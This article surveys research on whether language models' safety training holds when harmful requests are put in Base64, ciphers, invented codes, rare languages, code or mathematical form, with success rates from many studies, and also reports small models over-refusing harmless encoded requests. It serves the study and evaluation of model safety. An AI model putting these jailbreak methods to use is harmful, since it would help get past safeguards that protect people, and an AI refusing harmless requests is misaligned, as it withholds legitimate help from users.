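# Testing whether AI safety training generalizes, using ciphers, rare languages and unfamiliar formats

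## What is being tested when a request is put in an unfamiliar form?

Putting a request in an unfamiliar form tests how far a language model's safety training generalizes. The tester takes a request that the model declines in ordinary English and rewrites it in a cipher, a rare language or some other unusual notation, without changing its meaning. If the model answers, its earlier refusal depended on the request's form as well as its content. Some researchers run these tests to find weaknesses that an attacker could use. Others want to learn what safety training taught the model, which takes more care, because one harmful answer is enough to prove that a weakness exists but doesn't show what caused it.

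### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A text model practises one task, predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. This produces a base model with broad abilities, which has picked up grammar, facts, programming languages, many human languages and incidental knowledge such as how Morse code works.

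Developers then refine the base model on much smaller, more carefully chosen sets of material. They show it good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) and reward or penalise its own answers (reinforcement learning). Safety training is the part of this stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and behave as its developer intends.

Safety training traditionally taught models to refuse, usually with a short apology and a statement that they cannot help. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe the weakness of that approach. Refusal training sorts prompts into safe and unsafe, so the response depends heavily on how a prompt comes across. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests, neither in cipher, for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. One read like an engineering exercise and the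 other was blunter about its purpose. o3 answered the first in full and refused the second.

OpenAI's remedy, which it built into GPT-5, was to score the answer instead of the question. The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer gets zero reward, however innocent the question sounded. Testers therefore can't just count refusals, because a model can also pass by giving harmless general guidance.

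### Inside and outside the training distribution

A training distribution is the range of inputs from which the training examples came, including how common each kind of input is. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. Photographs of the same forks under lighting that the developer held back from training are still inside the distribution. A new fork of similar design is near the edge, and the essay places most evaluations of AI systems there too. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table, is far outside.

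A request is unfamiliar relative to a particular body of training data, and a language model has had at least two. A question in Yoruba may be similar to text in the pretraining data but very different from anything in the safety training data. Developers seldom publish their safety data, but open datasets give a rough idea of what it contains. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets and found that 113 were entirely in English and another 10 entirely in Chinese. Most of the 144 were made to evaluate models and only six to train them on good conversations, so they are an imperfect guide to what developers train on. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) still describes safety datasets as heavily English-centric, and offers a method for producing them in 60 languages.

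### Two ways for safety training to fail

Most tests that put a request in an unfamiliar form are based on a hypothesis from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to avoid. They proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. For instance, it might include a harmless-looking instruction about style that makes a refusal an unlikely continuation of the text. The model can read the harmful request, and its safety training covers requests of that sort, but the other aims outweigh safety.

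Mismatched generalization occurs when a model's abilities extend to some kind of input but its safety training does not. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard encoding that turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. They reason that pretraining text contains enough Base64 for a large model to learn to read it, and even to follow instructions written in it, while safety training probably contains nothing so unnatural. The model has therefore had no practice at refusing requests in Base64, and its tendency to be helpful should lead it to answer them. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 did answer a good part of the test requests. The explanation remains an inference, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had opened its training process to inspection.

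*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) restates the hypothesis in terms of which pretraining text the safety data covers. The safety data marks out a helpful region and a harmful region within that text. Objectives compete where the two regions overlap. Text outside both regions is open to mismatched generalization, and some text will always be outside them because no dataset of human preferences can cover everything in pretraining. The paper adds a further weakness, lack of robustness, which occurs in parts of the harmful region where examples are too sparse for safety training to withstand small perturbations.

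Forms of request that safety training did not cover are where to look for failures, but a gap in coverage does not guarantee one. The training is meant to teach the model a rule that it can apply beyond the examples it was trained on. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the concern as overfitting, in which safety training fits the patterns present at training time. Whether this happens in a given case has to be tested. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the evidence on languages, concludes that what models learn in English does not transfer reliably, which leaves open that it sometimes does.

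Wei and colleagues call for safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they guard. If a developer screens requests with a smaller, cheaper model that cannot decode Base64, the screen will pass encoded requests that the main model can read and act on. Human reviewers have the same trouble with text they cannot decipher. Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone does not help, because a larger model gains new abilities that safety training must also cover. GPT-4 could follow Base64 instructions, for example, while GPT-3.5 Turbo could not and was safe in that narrow respect. In their view, scale also does not resolve the conflict between objectives, because that conflict comes from what developers reward.

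The case for parity is strongest when the safeguard is a separate, weaker system. It is less straightforward for a model's own refusals, because the same network both reads the request and refuses it. The network can already decode the request, but its decoding may not be connected to its refusals.

### The steps of a probe

*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026), which studies whether training on trick questions makes models safer, represents a change of form as a wrapper *τ* that turns a prompt *S* into *τ*(*S*). The wrapper doesn't change the prompt's safety label *Y*, which is either harmful or harmless, so a model that responds to the content of a request should treat *S* and *τ*(*S*) alike. Under the paper's theory, safety is "not guaranteed by this training data" when the test wrappers vary in ways that the training questions hardly covered, though the model may still be safe.

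Testing a model by changing only the form of a request is stricter than the notation requires, because it keeps the request's whole meaning fixed, not just its label. To show the steps, we can use a mild request from Wei and colleagues, which asks what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign.

1. **Fix the meaning.** The tester asks the question in plain English and records the reply. Claude v1.3 refused. This is the plain-text baseline, and without it there is nothing to compare.
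2. **Change the form and nothing else.** The tester encodes the same sentence in Base64, from which anyone can recover it letter for letter. If the encoded prompt needs an extra line of explanation, the plain prompt gets a matching one.
3. **Confirm comprehension.** The tester checks separately that the model can read and answer Base64. It also helps to send a harmless twin in the same form, say a question about the tools a road crew needs to put up a stop sign.
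4. **Compare behavior.** Wei and colleagues sort replies into refusals, on-topic answers and a third class for unclear cases, such as those where the model did not understand.

Suppose that a model answers the harmless twin in both English and Base64, and declines the harmful question in English. If it also declines the harmful question in Base64, its safety training generalized to that form. If it answers, the training did not generalize, and mismatched generalization is the natural explanation because the model could read the encoded twin. Claude v1.3 did answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not understand the encoded question, which reveals nothing about its safety training. A model that declines both encoded questions looks safe, but it is reacting to the strangeness of the text, which nobody set out to teach it to do.

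Changing a request's form without changing its meaning is harder than it sounds. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that putting a harmful request in the past tense was often enough to get an answer. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% when they allowed 20 rewordings of each. Some of that increase comes from the extra attempts. The past tense also arguably changes the meaning slightly, since a question about how people once did something is closer to history than to instruction. Base64 avoids this problem because it encodes the exact text of the request, while translation falls somewhere in between.

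A tester also has to know whether the system includes filters as well as the model. Commercial chatbots often have filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. A refusal from such a chatbot may come from a filter, in which case it is not evidence about the model's training.

### Which forms, and why

The mismatched generalization hypothesis predicts that safety training will fail most often on forms that pretraining covered well but safety training barely covered. The table sorts the common forms by those two properties. Its entries are estimates based on how often each form appears in ordinary text and on what is known about open safety datasets.

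| Form | Example | Coverage in pretraining | Likely coverage in safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character encodings | Base64, Morse code | Good for the common ones | Very low in 2023, probably higher now for the famous ones |
| Substitution ciphers | ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places | Moderate for ROT13, thin for unusual ciphers | Low |
| Rare languages | Yoruba, Khmer, Javanese | Thin, but made of natural text | Low |
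| Transliteration | Hindi in Latin letters | Moderate, mostly informal writing | Low |
| Mixed languages | A sentence that moves between English and Hindi | Moderate, mostly informal writing | Low |
| Language games | Pig Latin | Many explanations, few long texts | Low |
| Freshly invented codes | A code that the tester makes up for the occasion | None; the model has to learn it from the prompt | None |
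| Code and structured data | A request inside a program or a JSON record | Very good | Patchy, and growing as developers train models to use tools |

Neither stage of training can have included an invented code, so the model has no examples of reading it or of refusing requests written in it. If the model learns the code from the prompt and still declines harmful requests, its refusals must depend on what the requests mean. With the other forms, the model might refuse only because the developer included that form in the training set.

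That explanation becomes more plausible over time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples that included the past tense, and found that this could defend against past-tense requests. Developers could do the same for any form that becomes well known as an attack. A model's refusal of Base64 requests in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of general safety than it would have been in early 2023.

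### Three meanings of "shallow"

Researchers often call safety training shallow when it fails such tests. The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and it is easy to mistake evidence that training is shallow in one sense for evidence that it is shallow in another.

Safety training can be shallow because it is tied to surface form. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) shows this without any encoding. It paired each of 150 harmful prompts with a harmless one that kept the alarming vocabulary but reversed the intention. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with standard reinforcement learning refused 98.67% of the harmful prompts and 94.67% of the harmless ones. The difference between these rates, which measures the model's selectivity, was 4 percentage points. This is a single small model, and the paper also promotes a remedy, but the results strongly suggest that the model was responding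 to words. A model that refuses because of certain words has little basis for refusing once a cipher removes them.

Safety training can also be shallow because it acts only on the first few words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave the term this meaning. A model produces a reply one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful reply *h* to a request *x* is a product:

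P(*h* | *x*) = P(first token of *h* | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, first token of *h*)

Safety training can stop a model from giving harmful replies by making harmful openings unlikely, without making the model any less likely to continue a harmful reply once it has begun. Qi and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open models. When they started the reply of a Llama 2 base model, without safety training, with a few words of refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. When they started the safety-trained version's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. Further training on examples that begin harmfully and then become safe cut that figure to 2.8%. Later methods have more effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports 2.7 times as much suppression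 of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens as with a standard method.

Finally, safety training can be shallow because it covers too narrow a range of situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give this as the cause of some of the bad behavior of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Nearly all the harmlessness training was chat, and the failures occurred when the model acted on its own with software tools. They suspect that a model reverts to its expectations from pretraining in situations that safety training covers too little. In their experiments, training on documents and stories about well-behaved AIs helped. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports no comparable benefit from a related method on realistic chat and agent tests, so how to widen the coverage is still in dispute.

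Probes that change a request's form test the first of these, whether refusal depends on surface form. They keep the situation the same, with a user asking a chatbot a question, and they need not change the opening of the reply. A model could pass all of these probes and still be unable to stop once it had begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues note that depth may have several dimensions. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) combines surface form with position in the reply, defining shallow alignment as refusal that depends on "superficial lexical patterns at the onset of generation". The two need different remedies, because teaching a model to recover halfway through a harmful English answer gives it no practice in recognising a harmful request in Base64.

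The two overlap when a tester also asks for an encoded reply. Encoding then removes the familiar opening words of a refusal as well as the familiar words of the request. Wei and colleagues found that encoding both the request and the reply worked far better than encoding either one alone. A test meant to isolate the effect of the request's form has to let the model answer in plain English.

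## What have ciphers and invented codes shown?

In 2023, GPT-4 answered about a third of one set of harmful requests when they were written in Base64. In another study that year, it answered most requests about crime written in Morse code or a simple letter-shift cipher, although the cipher was only part of the cause. Tests from 2026 suggest that Anthropic has almost fixed this problem for well-known encodings. Ciphers still change how smaller open models behave, sometimes making them refuse harmless requests as well. Recent commercial models also still answer harmful requests that are restated in a new form, such as a mathematics problem, rather than encoded letter for letter.

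### Base64 in 2023

Wei and colleagues collected 16 harmful requests that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 and 16 from Anthropic's records of red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Examples like these had guided the models' safety training, so the content should have been familiar even when the form was new. The researchers labelled the replies by hand but didn't grade them for accuracy, so the figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how often they gave usable harmful advice. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that got an on-topic answer.

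| How the request was sent | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Request and reply both in Base64 | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the reply in Base64 | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Bare Base64, with no instructions | 16% | 3% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's low rates in Base64 reflect its inability to read it: 91% of its replies to the fully encoded requests were unclear.

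Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply, but their figures barely support this. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered three of the 32 requests and Claude answered none. When only the reply was encoded, GPT-4 answered two and Claude answered one. The effect was large only when both were in Base64, with GPT-4 answering 11 requests and Claude 12. With so few requests, GPT-4's measured rate of 34% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 52%.

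This doesn't fit mismatched generalization neatly. If an unfamiliar request were enough to prevent a refusal, encoding the request alone should have produced most of the effect. An encoded reply also hides the opening words of a refusal, so the Base64 result probably reflects two kinds of shallow training.

Other letter-level changes got fewer answers. GPT-4 answered 16% of requests in ROT13, but 62% of its replies were unclear, as were 91% of Claude's. GPT-4 answered 9% of requests in leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits and symbols, and Claude answered none. When told to reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data, GPT-4 answered 34% of requests, the same share as with Base64, even though the requests were in plain English. Claude answered 9% with the same instruction.

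The study also used a second, larger set of 317 requests, which GPT-4 generated and the researchers did not look at until they had collected the results. They kept only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused in plain form, and tested only the three most successful methods on them. Two of those methods combined Base64 with instructions that made a refusal less likely, and they got answers to between 86% and 93% of the requests. Base64 by itself was not among the three, so these results confirm that the combinations worked but provide no further evidence about the effect of form alone.

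### CipherChat, with and without a cipher

Later in 2023, in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues introduced CipherChat, a framework for holding whole conversations with a model in cipher. They drew 199 requests from each of 11 domains, including crime, insults and privacy, and tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in Chinese and English. In the prompt, they told the model to act as an expert in the cipher, explained how the cipher worked, and gave three example exchanges with unsafe answers. A program deciphered the replies, and GPT-4 judged whether they were unsafe. The researchers compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones in the crimes domain, and the two agreed 96.3% of the time on average.

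Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unsafe answer to any of the crime requests in plain text. In English, GPT-4's unsafe-response rate was 55.3% in Morse code, 68.3% in ASCII (the numbers computers use for letters) and 73.4% in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter three places. Of these three encodings, GPT-3.5 Turbo could hold a conversation only in ASCII, where its rate was 37.2%. Averaged over all 11 domains, the ASCII rates were 72.1% for GPT-4 and 23.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rates in Chinese were generally lower.

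These figures are hard to interpret because GPT-4's unsafe-response rate was about the same, 70.9%, in a condition that used no real cipher. The researchers told the model that it was an expert in "Cipher Code" and gave it unsafe examples, but kept the whole conversation in ordinary language. Role-play and unsafe examples were therefore enough to produce a similar rate without any encoding. The name "Cipher Code" also mattered, since the rate fell to 1.0% when the researchers replaced it with "English" in that prompt.

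Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt one at a time, and the results show that the ciphers had some effect. The table gives GPT-4's unsafe-response rates for the English crime requests.

| What the prompt contained | Morse | Caesar | ASCII | No encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role instruction and unsafe examples | 55.3% | 73.4% | 68.3% | 70.9% |
| Unsafe examples only | 60.8% | 52.8% | 57.8% | 1.0% |
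| Role instruction and harmless examples | 39.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Role instruction only | No valid replies | No valid replies | 6.5% | 3.0% |

The second row is good evidence that form matters. With unsafe examples but no role instruction, GPT-4 almost never misbehaved in plain text and misbehaved more than half the time in cipher. The third row is arguably better evidence, because the prompt doesn't show the model how to give a harmful answer. In that row, the Morse and Caesar rates stayed high, but the ASCII rate fell almost to the plain-text level, even though GPT-4 could read and write ASCII more reliably than Morse or Caesar. Mismatched generalization can explain the Morse and Caesar results, but not why safety training still worked in ASCII.

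These comparisons have the same limitation as the Base64 test, because GPT-4 was writing in cipher as well as reading it. However, Anthropic's Claude 2, a model from the same period, could converse in ASCII and gave no unsafe answers in a sample of 50.

Program code also differs sharply from ordinary prose. *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety training carries over to code by placing requests inside unfinished programs. It carried over less well to less popular programming languages. Claude 2 responded unsafely 24% of the time in Python and 74% in Go, and a later version of GPT-4 went from 12% to 40%.

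Ren and colleagues also reran CipherChat's no-encoding condition on a different set of 520 harmful requests. The same version of GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 39% of them, the later version to 19% and Claude 2 to 4%. The 70.9% figure evidently depended on the requests chosen and the model version, so comparing it directly with any later cipher result would be misleading.

### Familiar encodings since 2024

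The most useful figure for the models of 2024 comes from a baseline in a paper that proposes a more elaborate attack. *RoguePrompt* (2026) sent requests in plain Base64 to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro for comparison, with three attempts per request. The models accepted and decoded about 93% of the requests but carried out only about 17%. In some of the other cases, the model may have just translated the text back into English without answering or refusing. The 17% is close to the 16% that GPT-4 answered in bare Base64 in 2023, though the requests differ and three attempts give a model more chances to comply.

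By mid-2025, results were more mixed. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own models, in an exchange where each company evaluated the other's models. It used 60 forbidden questions and about 20 variations of each. Base64 and ROT13 variants produced only "scattered hits" on the Claude models. Those models were most vulnerable to requests rephrased in the past tense, which remain in readable English. OpenAI's o3 resisted the past tense better, and most of its failures came from Base64-style prompts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason at length before answering, remained susceptible to light encodings. OpenAI does not give a rate for each encoding, and the automatic grader made so many mistakes that OpenAI staff reviewed a large selection of results by hand.

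The largest test of current models covers only Anthropic's. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) applied six fixed transformations to 7,826 harmful requests, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. The transformations included Base64 and character ciphers, splitting a request into pieces, role-play and two other kinds of template. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models rated it harmful. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.8 gave 80 harmful answers (0.17%) and Claude Fable 5 gave 17 (0.04%).

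Franco pools the results for the six transformations, so there is no separate figure for ciphers. But even if one transformation had caused all 80 of Opus 4.8's failures, that transformation's success rate would be only about 1%. Attacks succeeded much more often when an attacking model could reword a request many times and build on the promising versions, with rates of 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

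It is less clear what the low rates show about safety training, because the study had no harmless twins and no comprehension check. A model that refused all strange text would produce the same numbers. Fable 5 gave an empty reply, which can never be harmful, to 44% of prompts in the two groups of attacks for which Franco counted empty replies. The result also may not hold for later models. Franco did not run the fixed transformations on Fable 5.1, which was less robust than Fable 5 to rewording and persuasion. The public evidence on OpenAI's current models covers only jailbreaks in general. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to them than GPT-5.6 Sol.

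Franco attributes the near-zero rates to safety training that has fixed well-documented vulnerabilities. If so, the rates are weak evidence of how models respond to codes that developers did not anticipate.

### Invented codes

Invented codes avoid this problem, but in 2023 the test could not be run with codes that replace individual letters. Yuan and colleagues tried a random substitution alphabet, but the models could not use it even with more than ten examples, so there were no conversations in which to test their safety.

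Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, reports that newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can now learn an arbitrary cipher from the prompt, and that their safety behavior weakens or disappears when they use it. Demonstrations like this show that the failure exists in current models, but not how common it is.

*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) tested a somewhat different situation, in which the researchers first adapted the models to the new form. Llama 3 8B, an open model, failed on 14% of a standard set of harmful requests in ordinary text and on 66% in the transformed text. Together, these results are a reason to doubt that the progress on Base64 reflects a general ability to recognise harmful requests in any readable form.

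### Smaller open models

Many familiar ciphers are a poor test of smaller models because the models often cannot read them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped ROT13 because none of the models it tested could decode it, and left Llama 3.1 8B out of the Base64 test because that model could not decode Base64. Two larger models, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, could read Base64 and gave harmful responses to 20.9% and 17.8% of 150 requests.

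Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, avoided this problem by changing the appearance of letters. One of their encodings replaces letters with near-identical characters, and the other uses the bold alphabet that Unicode, the international catalogue of characters, provides for mathematics. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on a matching topic.

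Tests of this sort usually place the encoded text inside a template that announces an encoding and asks the model to work with it. To separate the effect of the template from that of the encoding, Zhang and colleagues also sent the template with the request in ordinary letters, a condition that would have been useful in CipherChat. Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate for harmful requests, then for harmless ones. The bold-letter figures come from a separate run.

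| Model | Plain English | Template only | Template and look-alike letters | Template and bold letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% / 10% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 99% | 59% / 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% / 11% | 92% / 12% | 88% / 33% | 86% / 9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96% / 16% | 98% / 46% | 93% / 50% | 44% / 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% / 1% | 60% / 12% | 91% / 64% | Could not read it |

The four models refused 88% to 98% of harmful requests in look-alike letters, but the results for the harmless twins show that these rates alone are not enough to judge safety. Llama refused essentially everything, so its selectivity was zero. The template caused most of the loss, since Llama already refused 83% of harmless requests with the template and unchanged letters. Qwen hardly reacted to the template and was still fairly selective after the letters changed. In CipherChat the surrounding text made GPT-4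 look less safe, while here the template made Llama look safer. In both cases it would be wrong to attribute the whole effect to the encoding.

Bold letters had nearly the opposite effect. Tülu refused 96% of harmful requests in plain English but only 44% in bold, although it could read the bold letters perfectly and hardly ever refused harmless requests written in them. Mismatched generalization predicts this pattern, and the result is cleaner evidence for it than the 2023 studies offer. However, Zhang and colleagues counted refusals, not harmful answers, so some of the other 56% of replies may have been harmless. They also did not run the template-only condition alongside the bold letters, but in the earlier run the template had barely changed how often Tülu refused harmful requests.

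The two encodings look almost equally trivial to a human, but Llama became far too cautious in one and less safe in the other, so averaging the results across ciphers would hide both failures.

Separate safety filters do worse still on real ciphers. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two open models that screen prompts for a larger one. Neither blocked more than 2% of harmful requests in any cipher tested. This supports Wei and colleagues' argument for safety-capability parity, at least where the main model can read a cipher that its filter cannot. When a user writes in cipher, a developer with such a filter is in practice relying on the main model's refusals.

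### Structured formats and restated requests

Evidence on structured formats is thinner and less consistent. In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI found that style changes and JSON formatting had largely stopped working on their own against the Claude 4 models. Failure First's *Annual Report 2026* (2026), which compiles attack results on 231 models, found that leading models gave unsafe responses 20% to 47% of the time when a prompt required a fixed format, up from under 10%. That range pools many models and prompts, so it is weak evidence about any particular model or prompt.

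The two findings may be compatible, because a format can be harmless alone and still add to the effect of something else. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports that, in tests on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, one formatting device succeeded in one of seven categories of harm by itself and in five of the seven when combined with a second. The tests used only 70 prompts on one fairly small model, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern, which matches what Wei and colleagues saw when they combined Base64 with other instructions.

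ASCII art, in which words are drawn with keyboard characters, has had less attention recently. The best-known test, *ArtPrompt*, dates from 2024. Neither Franco's six transformations nor the seven encodings that Zhang and colleagues screened include ASCII art, so the low failure rates for Base64 and simple ciphers may not apply to it.

Mathematical encoding still causes clear failures in recent commercial models. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) reports that recasting harmful requests as mathematical problems raised the rate of unsafe responses from 2.5% to 13–32% for GPT-5 and from 16.4% to 58–67% for Gemini 3 Flash. Fixed encodings produced far lower rates on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, though the studies used different models, requests and judges. In the mathematical tests with the highest rates, a language model rewrote each request, which can change the request's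 apparent purpose as well as its notation. Some of the difference may therefore come from the new framing. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were also much more vulnerable to reframing than to ciphers.

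## What have rare languages and scripts shown?

In 2023, translating a harmful request into a rare language often got GPT-4 to answer it. As of late 2026, the outcome depends heavily on the model. In one test, some open models gave almost no harmful answers in any language. In another, ten widely used models gave unsafe answers to an average of 22% to 44% of the requests they had handled safely in English. Writing a language in another alphabet or mixing it with English can also weaken refusals. The size of these effects is uncertain, partly because studies differ in how they count replies that neither refuse nor help.

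### Translation in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate harmful English requests into 12 languages, grouped by how much text exists in each, and sent the translations to GPT-4. The share of requests that got past GPT-4's safeguards was under 1% in English, under 15% in the high-resource group and 79% in the low-resource group. The 79% counts a request as a success if GPT-4 answered it in any one of the low-resource languages, so the rate for a single language was lower.

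Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 was capable enough in rare languages to produce harmful content, although earlier research had shown that language models perform worse in them, perhaps too poorly to help an attacker. Mismatched generalization predicts this result, since it holds that a model's capabilities can extend to inputs where its safety training does not.

Soon afterwards, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, released MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages that researchers still use. For users who simply ask in their own language, without trying to get around safeguards, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. When an attacker added a malicious instruction to the translated request, ChatGPT's unsafe-response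 rate was 80.92% and GPT-4's was 40.71%. As with CipherChat, these higher figures reflect both the form of the request and the added instruction, so the threefold difference is the better measure of the effect of language alone.

*The Language Barrier* (2024) found that in lower-resource languages, models gave more harmful answers but also less relevant ones, because they were worse at following instructions. A fall in refusals can therefore overstate how much useful help an attacker gets.

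### Ten models in 79 languages

The broadest recent test is by Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, who compared ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone's measure counts only requests that the model answered safely in English:

bypass rate in language *L* = (requests answered safely in English and unsafely in *L*) / (requests answered safely in English)

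Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 requests unsafely in English, and answers the same 20 plus 24 others unsafely in Yoruba. Its unsafe-response rate in Yoruba is 44%, but 20 of those 44 failures also occurred in English. The bypass rate covers only the 80 requests that the model answered safely in English, so it is 24 out of 80, or 30%. Without this correction, a model with poor safety training in every language would seem to have a translation problem.

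Migone found that the ten models' mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, so none of them reliably behaved as it did in English. The failures were concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same across models. Welo Data (2026), a company that published what appears to be an earlier version of the same study, found that the worst affected were the Niger-Congo family, which includes Yoruba, Swahili and Zulu, and the Nilo-Saharan family. It also reported that unsafe answers about hate and discrimination rose from below 10% in English to 40–50% in several low-resource languages. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), an account of that earlier version, adds that a language's usual word order made no meaningful difference. The company attributes the pattern to how much data exists for each family, though word order was the only grammatical feature it tested.

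The ranking of languages is uncertain because machine translation sometimes produces garbled or repetitive text. If this happens most often in the language families where models seem least safe, bad translation could account for part of the pattern. Migone acknowledges this confound in the ordering that the models share. The differences between models are more reliable, since they remained significant under every control that Migone applied. A bad translation affects every model that receives it, so it does not easily explain why one model fails in a language where another does not.

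The study also gives a reason to distrust model rankings. Migone calculated the bypass rate in three ways, each restricting the comparison to requests that the model handled safely in English. All three estimate the same quantity from the same replies, yet nine of the ten models changed rank between them. This can happen because the restriction gives each model a different set of requests. A model that handles nearly everything safely in English is scored on nearly all the requests, including borderline ones, while a laxer model is scored only on those it most readily refuses. The results are good evidence that these models as a group have a translation problem, but they don't reliably show which model is safest.

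### Models that hardly change between languages

Other tests from 2026 found much smaller effects in some models. *How I Aligned Your Model* compares eight open models on translated harmful requests. The table gives unsafe-response rates for six of them in selected languages.

| Language | Qwen 27B | gpt-oss | Gemma 31B | Llama 70B | Olmo 32B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 11.9% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
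| Chinese | 0.2% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 12.2% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Czech | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 11.3% | 16.3% |
| Albanian | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 5.1% | 17.6% | 19.5% |
| Bengali | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 6.8% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| Amharic | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.7% | 5.0% | 3.9% | 9.0% |

Qwen and gpt-oss answered harmfully less than 1% of the time throughout. Olmo and Apertus did noticeably worse outside English, while Llama was about seven times as likely to answer harmfully in English as in Czech. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) also found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English.

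The rates also don't rise consistently as languages get rarer. Olmo's rate was 17.6% in Albanian but 3.9% in Amharic, which has even less text online. However, the Amharic figures call for caution because they exclude degenerate replies. Apertus 70B fell into repetitive loops on most Amharic prompts, so its 9.0% rate is based on a small, unrepresentative share of its replies.

Results from commercial chatbots are also better than the 2023 figures suggest. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Single translated requests were ineffective at jailbreaking them, but conversations over several turns worked better. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested how well models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in ten African languages. Strong models, both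 open and closed, kept much of their English performance, but separate safety filters, or guard models, got sharply worse, as they did with ciphers.

These results show that not every model loses its safety training when requests are translated. They don't contradict Migone's, because the tests used different models, requests and judges, and nearly all of Migone's languages are rarer than Czech or Chinese.

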